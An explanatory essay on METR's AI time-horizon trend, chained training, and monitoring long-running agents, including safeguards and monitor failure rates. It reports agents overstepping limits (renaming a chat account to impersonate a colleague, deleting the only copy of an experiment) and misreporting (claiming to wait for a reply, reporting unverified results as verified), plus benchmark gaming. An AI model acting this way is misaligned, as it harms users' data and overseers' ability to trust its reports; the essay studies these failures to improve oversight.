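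Looking inside a model may not be an easier way to test whether it has learned the real structure of a problem. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) studied 16 small models and found that those that solved reordered problems more accurately also tended to represent the different orders more distinctly. This is only a correlation, and it weakened on the deepest problems after Tao accounted for model size. But it means that representations that change with the order of the facts aren't good evidence of a shortcut.

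## What chained training means for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress extend the growth trend in METR's 50% time horizon. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has called the underlying benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If training on chains of short tasks makes models reliable over many steps in general, developers have a cheap way to keep this trend going. If the gains are limited to certain kinds of chain, test scores could keep rising while models' performance on ordinary work lags behind.

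### How METR estimates a time horizon

To find out how long a task is, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for attempts that cheated. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time *t*, which amounts to

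P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer, two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than that, and someone who already knew the code might also need much less time.

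Chaining tasks together doesn't necessarily make a long task in METR's sense. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems could be split among many people. By the same rule, a Marathoner chain of five unrelated projects is only as long as its longest project. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. Training on independent tasks can therefore raise a measured horizon only if it teaches something that carries over to this different kind of work.

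### The trend and its limits

In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the best models almost always completed tasks that took people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. The 50% horizon, the length of task that models complete half the time, had doubled roughly every seven months for six years.

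According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind those figures took people eight hours or less, so the suite was running out of tasks hard enough for new models. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which kept the method but enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and its current estimate for the model is about 4.9 hours.

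Even the larger suite soon had too few hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing METR's data file, gives an estimate of 17.4 hours for that model, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55.1. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, few harder ones are left to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half.

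METR's newest results come from a suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents them as evidence on how far public models could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This fits the earlier figures well, since a year of growth at that rate would raise the 4.9-hour horizon of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, to 49 hours. But most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

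In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

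For a forecast, the growth rate matters more than the current horizon. If the horizon estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, it is off by 3.3 doublings, which would take about two years on METR's original trend and one year on the current trend. By contrast, getting from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and more than three years if it doubles every seven months.

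It is also unclear whether every doubling of the time horizon is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This might explain some fast progress in the past, but it explains the recent pace less easily, because the horizons of current models are well beyond 30 minutes.

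Training could also raise the measured horizon without making models better at long work in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of the original tasks lasting a few hours were cybersecurity contests, and that the task descriptions were public. A developer could have raised its score by training on similar contests. The essay doesn't show that anyone did this, but scores could rise this way even if no developer intended it, because developers train heavily on self-contained software tasks with automatic tests, and METR's tasks are mostly of that kind.

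### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation for METR's curves. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. Its chance of getting through a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

and its 50% horizon *h* works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. This is the formula for independent step errors with human minutes in place of steps. The appeal of the idea is that nobody has to decide what counts as a step.

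Later analyses mostly went against it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes how Hamilton and others fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve, in which

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. Hamilton found values of *κ* between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded in 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

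This pattern can appear even if an agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each kind. Across both kinds together, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a much bigger difference than a single constant rate would produce. The overall failure rate seems to fall because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind.

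*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that results from a collection of different tasks can't separate these two explanations. Ord had also mentioned the problem in a footnote to his original proposal.

METR's repeated attempts suggest that success depends heavily on differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had failed at the same constant rate on all of these tasks, the first two groups would each have contained fewer than 7% of them.

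So GPT-5's horizon reflected which two-hour tasks it could do more than how long it could work without a mistake. Chained training mainly targets mistakes that build up over a task, and these probably account for many of the mixed results. A task that a model fails six times out of six is more likely to require something the model doesn't know or can't work out, and practice at working for longer may not teach it that.

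### Horizons at 80% and 99%

A 50% success rate is too low for most work that nobody will check. If the failure rate is constant and the 50% horizon is *h*, the horizon for a success rate *q* is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32), and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth (0.0145). The table compares the predicted 80% horizons with the measured ones that Metavert lists.

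| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes |

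Every measured horizon is shorter than the prediction, usually by about half. The uncertainty is large, and for Opus 4.5 the 95% confidence interval of 21 to 105 minutes includes the predicted value. The six results also come from the same tasks, so they aren't independent. Still, they fit the Weibull curves better than a constant failure rate. Opus 4.6 more than doubled the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 but increased the 80% horizon by less than half.

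Estimates of the 99% horizon depend mostly on the curve assumed. For the early Mythos Preview, a constant failure rate would give a 99% horizon of about 15 minutes. Extending METR's logistic curve through the two measured horizons gives between three and four minutes, and a Weibull curve through the same two points gives less than two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. METR does expect 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

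### Two forecasts

If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, developers have to cut that rate per hour of human work by about 90% each year to keep the horizon doubling every 3.6 months. Chaining could help if it teaches general reliability. The shortage of expert-written long tasks would then no longer be much of an obstacle, and horizons could keep growing at the current rate or faster.

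Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes an argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that makes this forecast more plausible. She observes that one hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, while a project that takes months divides fairly naturally into pieces. Very few year-long tasks are as hard to divide as an hour-long bug fix. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it. A chain of short tasks would then resemble a long project more closely than it seems to.

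Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't expect this to work completely. People on a large project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who don't understand it might take two months. Chains that a program builds leave out the work of dividing the project, because somebody has already decided where each task begins and ends.

The other forecast is that chained training mostly teaches models to handle particular structures. If so, horizons on well-specified, automatically graded tasks would keep growing, because developers can make endless training tasks that resemble them, while ordinary work would improve more slowly. The experiments on small models give some support to both forecasts. Models trained on linked maths problems did better on unlinked problems, but the model trained on tables in a compact view couldn't do the same work when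 shown the tables in full.

METR's repeated attempts at tasks can show whether models are becoming more reliable at things they can already do or gaining new skills. Greater reliability should move tasks from "sometimes solved" to "always solved", while new skills should move them from "never solved" to "sometimes solved". A single horizon figure combines both kinds of progress, so it can double through either one.

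### Does a longer task cost more to learn?

Forecasters used to expect that training a model to do long tasks would take far more computation than training it to do short ones. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, by a researcher at Epoch AI, examines the idea that the computation needed to learn a task grows with its "horizon length". The term has a different meaning here, which is how long a learner waits to find out whether an action was a good one. Someone balancing a pole finds out in less than a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years, up to 100 million times as long. If computation rises in proportion to the wait, a model of the same size needs up to 100 million times as much to learn to run a company as to balance a pole.

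The essay finds weak theoretical support for the hypothesis and inconclusive experimental evidence. It also raises the practical objection that developers can do most of their training on short tasks and then use a small amount of long practice. Suppose a model needs 10,000 practice tasks. If each takes 40 hours, the total is 400,000 hours of work. If 10,000 one-hour tasks and 500 forty-hour tasks work equally well, the total is 30,000 hours. Multiplying the hours needed for one-hour tasks by 40 would therefore overestimate the total by a factor of about 13.

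Chained training is an attempt to get this saving, and whether it succeeds depends on how much of the short practice transfers to long tasks. Even with the curriculum in Motwani and colleagues' theorem, the number of attempts per update still grows in proportion to the number of links. Each attempt also gets longer, so an update on chains twice as long takes about four times as much compute.

Chaining also doesn't provide feedback on consequences that appear long after an attempt ends. If a model practises on five software projects, it gets feedback at the end of the attempt, perhaps after 40 hours, on whether its tests passed, but never on whether the next team could maintain its code a year later. The hypothesis could therefore be wrong about how much training a model needs to carry out thousands of steps and still be roughly right about how much it needs to make decisions with slow consequences.

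### Progress faster than expected

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March she thought this much too conservative. Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, which she had not expected until several months later. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least once and four of them reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though she doubted that METR could measure it.

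The working week that METR reported for GPT-6 Astra in November is well above her January forecast and below her March one. Newer models may have gone further. Her January underestimate shows that progress on METR's software tasks was faster than an informed forecaster had expected. That doesn't help much in choosing between the two forecasts about chaining, because both predict rapid gains on tasks like these.

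Paid freelance work is a better test, since nobody assembled it from pieces for a benchmark. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% at high effort. Such a large improvement in 13 months counts against any claim that recent progress exists only on artificial tests.

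The same results also show that a model's time horizon is a poor guide to how well it does other kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models with a horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, scored only about 21% on the freelance projects. Fable 5.2 did about twice as well.

### Ordinary work

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, not one of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings.

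A longer run of correct steps wouldn't fix most of these faults, since an agent that settles for its first idea may still carry it out perfectly. METR's November tests of judgement suggest the same. Models had to design evaluations that METR could use, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), staff didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal does report some progress on the design task, where Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

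OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures on the work its researchers assign to agents. The table shows how often agents finished these tasks without help, as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

At a constant failure rate, success on tasks twice as long would have been the square of these shorter-task rates, or about 5% in March and 21% in October. The actual rates were much higher, so length mattered less than the simple formula predicts. The kind of task seems to matter more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished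 model. Code is one of the easiest things to check automatically, so a lack of checkable training tasks can't fully explain the failures on ordinary work.

A rough calculation treats the shorter tasks as three hours long and the longer ones as six. A logistic curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. The 80% figures are very uncertain because they come from extending the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. The researchers also changed what they delegated over those months. If they gave agents harder work as the agents improved, that could have hidden real gains in reliability.

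Naam reaches a similar conclusion from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). As Faisal summarises it, the 80% horizon on real work is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI after an adjustment. Naam calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long for the same models, and that the gap is growing.

The comparison at 80% probably exaggerates the gap. Some tasks researchers delegate may be impossible, for example because the agent lacks a file or the idea was never going to work. Naam lists this among the objections to his argument. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. At a constant failure rate, this shortens its 80% horizon to about a quarter of what it would be if every task were possible. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

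Impossible tasks can't explain the gap at 50%. If the same 15% of tasks are impossible, the 50% horizon falls by only about a quarter, but a working week is about 17 times as long as 2.4 hours. Part of this difference may come from how the two organisations measure human time, since METR's professionals start without knowledge of the project and OpenAI's researchers know theirs well. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

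Forecasts depend on whether this gap stays constant. If it stays at a factor of 17, forecasts based on METR's trend would come true about 15 months late, at the current doubling time. But OpenAI's figures suggest that the 50% horizon on delegated work doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. If that is right, the delay is getting longer, as we would expect if training mainly improves performance on tasks that resemble the training. These figures are weak evidence, because they cover only seven months at one company and the mix of tasks changed during that time.

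### Why nobody can credit the trend to chaining

The leading laboratories don't disclose whether they use chained data, or how much. METR had unusually good access when it wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. Nothing indicates that the redactions were about chained tasks, but they show that an outside evaluator who sees how a laboratory builds its models may not be able to share what it learns.

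Time horizons doubled every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, before researchers published the experiments on chained training, so chaining probably didn't cause most of that trend. It could have contributed to the faster growth since then, but so could more reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, better harnesses, or the use of AI in AI research. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and The Rundown AI reports that METR considered AI assistance the likely cause of most of that increase.

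The public experiments are too small to show whether chained training produces lasting competence at long tasks. Chaining alone raised Marathoner's scores by only two to four points, in a comparison that may have been unfair. A laboratory could learn far more by training one copy of a large model on chained tasks and another on the same tasks separately, then testing both on long tasks that nobody had divided into pieces. If any laboratory has done this, it hasn't published the result.

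## Monitoring agents over long runs

An agent that is as reliable at step 500 as at step 5 needs only light supervision once it has passed enough tests. But an agent whose competence holds only for familiar lengths and formats can pass the same tests and then fail under conditions nobody tested. Its supervisor needs to know in what ways long runs usually fail and whether a monitor would detect those failures.

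### How long runs fail

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues introduced HORIZON, a set of tasks they had lengthened to see what would go wrong. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, the command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

They started from short tasks they knew were solvable. On the command line and in databases, they added steps that an agent couldn't skip, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. On websites and with the robot arms, they joined several independent tasks into one, much as Zhang and colleagues did to train Marathoner. In one of the joined web tasks, the agent had to add laundry detergent to a wish list and find the total of its latest cancelled order. It did both, finding a total of $365.42, but then decided that it still had to add a detergent and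 started searching again.

GPT-5-mini's success rate with the robot arms fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks got longer. Even if the tasks had doubled in length each time, independent errors would have lowered the rate only to 86%, 74% and 54%. The percentages are consistent with only 27 attempts at each length, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40, it agreed well with a human expert, and better than two human experts agreed with each other.

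| Setting | Failed runs | Planning errors | Another common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 582 | 74.9% | Missed or unexpected changes in the environment, 11.3% |
| Command line | 1,282 | 36.7% | Misunderstood or unclear instructions, 25.9% |
| Databases | 53 | 79.3% | False assumptions, 7.5% |
| Robot arms | 78 | 94.9% | All others together, 5.1% |

The robot-arm figure is less informative than it looks because the agent had to write its whole plan before the arms moved. It never saw the result of an action, so it could hardly have failed in any other way.

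The two models also failed differently. Information that no longer fit in the context accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude more often missed a change in its environment (32.5%). Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and forgotten constraints dominate failures on long tasks. Their figures clearly support this for planning errors. But in their breakdown by model, forgotten constraints account for at most 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, though another of their charts implies a higher share.

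### When a mistake becomes a fact

An early mistake can do a lot of damage if later steps rely on it. In one database case that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so all the results are too high, and nothing in them reveals the problem. In a command-line case, a command fails without an error message and the agent carries on as if it had worked.

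Their category for errors that spread covers 0.1% of the command-line failures, or about one run, and none of the failures elsewhere. These figures are probably low more because of how they sorted the failures than because errors rarely spread. In their worked examples, at least, they categorized each failure by its immediate cause at the point where the run went wrong, so a bad plan that spoils the next 30 steps would count as a planning error.

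In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to separate new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. They collected 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human labels for the first mistake in each. Language models then classified 6,967 mistakes from the software engineering and computer use runs. New mistakes made up 58% of those in the first third of a run but only 39% in the last third, so most late mistakes were consequences of earlier ones.

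Mistakes also came in clusters. In software engineering, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. Some of this difference must come from pooling easy and hard runs, because a hard run has more wrong steps throughout. Self-conditioning may account for some of the rest.

In 84% of the failed runs, the last step looked correct, so a supervisor who read only the end would have missed the failure. When nothing was visibly broken, the agents themselves noticed their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

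Feedback from the environment made a large difference. Software-engineering agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed what they had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19% of their tasks. So an agent's record on code with good tests may be a poor guide to how much supervision it needs on other tasks.

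### Where errors enter

Only a small part of a long run may matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run of 98 actions in which only two had any outside effect. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat, and it renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. A monitor that gave every action equal attention would have devoted 98% of its attention to actions with no outside effect.

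This run is only an illustration. The main study, from November 2026, covers 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly answering questions that required research. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the error began, how it spread and whether anything contradicted it.

The typical error began 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure was visible. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude put the origin earlier than they did in 37 of these, usually because the plan already contained the wrong assumption. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,794 runs by coding agents in *Failure as a Process*. Failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until it was too late to recover.

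In 68 of the 95 runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed. They acted on it in only seven. In 19, they acknowledged the problem but carried on, as when an agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. Agents tried to correct the error in 34 runs, usually by changing the plan or trying again, but never fully removed it. Often the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

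These figures are weak evidence of how often agents recover in general, because the study included only failed runs and so left out any in which an agent fixed a mistake and went on to succeed. The study also has no second set of human annotations to check Claude's against, although the origin Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of the runs that had one.

### Which safeguards could reach them

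For every failed run, Claude also judged which safeguards could have seen the error and acted on the part of the system it affected.

| Safeguard | Runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 43% |
| A rule for stopping stalled runs | 40% |
| Recording where each stored fact came from | 38% |
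| Human review | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place. The figure for independent judges is especially optimistic because it measures whether the evidence was available, not whether a judge would have understood it. A rule for stopping stalled runs would have ended the wait for Alex Turner and could also limit over-persistence.

Restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it.

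One kind of restoration has experimental support. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used lightweight statistical monitors to flag runs that seemed to be going wrong. The system returned each flagged run to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and continued from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for sampling again, and raised overall success from 52% to 73%. The method may work well because it discards the conclusions the agent drew after that step, but it can't undo a message the agent has already sent.

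The harness needs monitoring too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had previously attributed 21 of these failures to some other agent.

### Why short tests can't certify long runs

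Suppose a company wants an agent to complete 500-step jobs 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins a job. Solving *p*⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99 gives an error rate per step of about 0.00002, or one mistake in 50,000 steps. If that were the agent's true error rate, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* steps would be

(1 − 0.00002)ⁿ

which falls to 5% when *n* is about 150,000. The company therefore needs about 150,000 steps without a single mistake before it can be 95% confident that the error rate is low enough. The requirement is looser if the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that repaired 90% of them could make one every 5,000 steps.

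A thousand flawless ten-step tests contain 10,000 steps in total. By the same calculation, they support a success rate of only about 86% on 500-step jobs.

Even that figure depends on mistakes being independent and conditions at step 400 being the same as at step 4. Full-length tests avoid most of this problem without requiring more steps. About 300 flawless runs of 500 steps, also 150,000 steps in total, support the 99% figure directly, even if mistakes cluster within a run or become more common towards the end, provided the test jobs resemble the real ones.

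Mittal's experiment shows that short tests can be badly misleading. Agents followed a hidden chain of links, and three models got a perfect score at both two and four steps.

| Model | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 attempts at each length. A model that succeeds in all 15 could have a true success rate as low as 82%. If accuracy per step were constant, that rate would fall to 45% at 16 steps. All three models did much worse than that, so the small sample doesn't explain the drop. Newer models would no doubt get further, but testers would still have to find where their accuracy begins to fall.

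Monitoring long runs is more important after chained training, because a model is most likely to do well in tests at the lengths it practised. Nie and colleagues trained a model on four-step chains, and it completed every four-step test but none of the 16-step ones.

### What length does to a monitor

A monitor that checks every step also has more chances to be wrong on a longer run. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of correct steps, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 correct steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.001%.

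If serious errors are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one in 100 long runs contains a serious error, and the monitor catches 80% of these errors but also raises an average of one false alarm per run. Over 1,000 runs, it would raise about eight correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. People who have to check that many false alarms may well stop taking alarms seriously. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss more real errors.

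A longer run can also help a monitor, because it has several chances to detect an error that persists. If it had an independent 30% chance of detecting a false belief at each step, it would detect the belief within ten steps 97% of the time. In practice, a monitor that misses a false belief once will probably miss it again.

Finding where a run first went wrong is harder. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 runs by tool-using agents. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful, and 20 language models tried to reproduce the labels. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly. It found the first harmful step, or correctly reported that there wasn't one, in 65.8% of runs.

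Fan, Ye and colleagues then looked at the longest quarter of the runs from each source. Accuracy on single steps fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and accuracy in finding the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7. We would expect this from compounding. To find a first error at step 10, a monitor has to judge the first nine steps correct and flag the tenth. If it judged each step correctly 95% of the time, independently, it would succeed 60% of the time at step 10 but only 8% at step 50.

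Length may not be the whole explanation, since longer runs also tend to involve harder tasks. These runs were also fairly short, averaging eight or nine steps. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on runs of roughly 20 to 200 steps. At best, the models found 26.8% of first mistakes in software engineering and 32.3% in computer use, and accuracy fell further as runs got longer. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from *AgentProcessBench*, which gives credit for recognising a run without errors.

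A monitor can stop a failing run without finding the exact step where it went wrong. The six models were better at judging whether a run had failed than at finding that step, but each was biased, either flagging too many good runs or missing too many bad ones. Repairing a run requires more precision, because going back to a point after the original mistake leaves the mistake in place.

Training can improve a monitor. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on labelled runs, and it located the first mistake in a run better than much larger models did. When they used it to choose among several attempts at each task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench. Scout also worked on scientific tasks, which were not part of its training. But those runs averaged ten steps, compared with about 30 for the coding and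 computer-use runs. The result is evidence that Scout can handle a new subject, but it doesn't show whether Scout can handle longer runs, and a trained monitor could depend on familiar lengths as much as a trained agent does.

Most of these tests also let the monitor read the finished run, but a live monitor sees only what has happened so far. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) addresses this by training a monitor on the beginnings of runs, counting each beginning as healthy if it ends before the first critical error that the agent doesn't correct.

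Chen and colleagues identify a further risk in their survey of 1,547 papers. As tasks get longer, a single pass or fail becomes less informative, so researchers increasingly judge individual steps, both to train agents and to evaluate them. If training and evaluation rest on the same mistaken idea of progress, the evaluation won't reveal the mistake.

### Checking when the format changes

If an agent's competence depends on the formats and lengths it has practised, supervisors should check it most carefully when these change. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, a model that was almost perfect with a compact view of its tables never completed a task when it was shown all of them. Switching between these views partway through a run could cause a similar failure. Before using such an agent, a developer can run the same tasks in every format the harness produces. During a run, the harness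 can prompt the agent to restate the current situation after each switch and compare the answer with its own records, though the experiment didn't test this check.

Context summaries are the most common change of this kind. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now summarise routinely, well before the context window is full. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text in another voice, which can affect what the agent treats as settled and how cautious it is.

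Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured what summaries leave out. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and no work derived from the original. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule could not be recovered. Some of the increase may come from the mix of models, because the later figures include only runs with many summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51.

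The same thing happened in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can usually work out what it is building from its own files, but it can't learn from them that a user told it not to touch a certain folder.

Ordinary test scores would not reveal this loss. The two models with the largest context windows that summarised regularly scored about the same however often they did so. Salle and colleagues also found no evidence that losing rules led agents to start breaking them, since the violations in their runs began before the first summary.

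The simplest precaution is to keep the user's instructions outside the summary and copy them word for word into each new context. Salle and colleagues didn't test this. *Slipstream* proposes checking each summary against the record of the run, which could also catch errors about the state of the work.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. In one run, which the benchmark still scored as solved, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

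Focusing the monitor on actions with lasting outside effects would also reduce false alarms. Suppose 20 steps in a 1,000-step run have such effects, roughly the proportion in the Alex Turner run. A monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate per step would raise a false alarm in 2% of runs if it checked only those steps, compared with 63% if it checked every step. The supervisor could then use a slower, more careful check at those steps, including human approval for the most serious ones.

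The check has to cover more than the wording of the command. A simple keyword search missed 77% of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found. Deleting a directory, for example, may be sensible or not depending on what it contains and whether there is another copy. A good check would therefore also look at the evidence behind the action.

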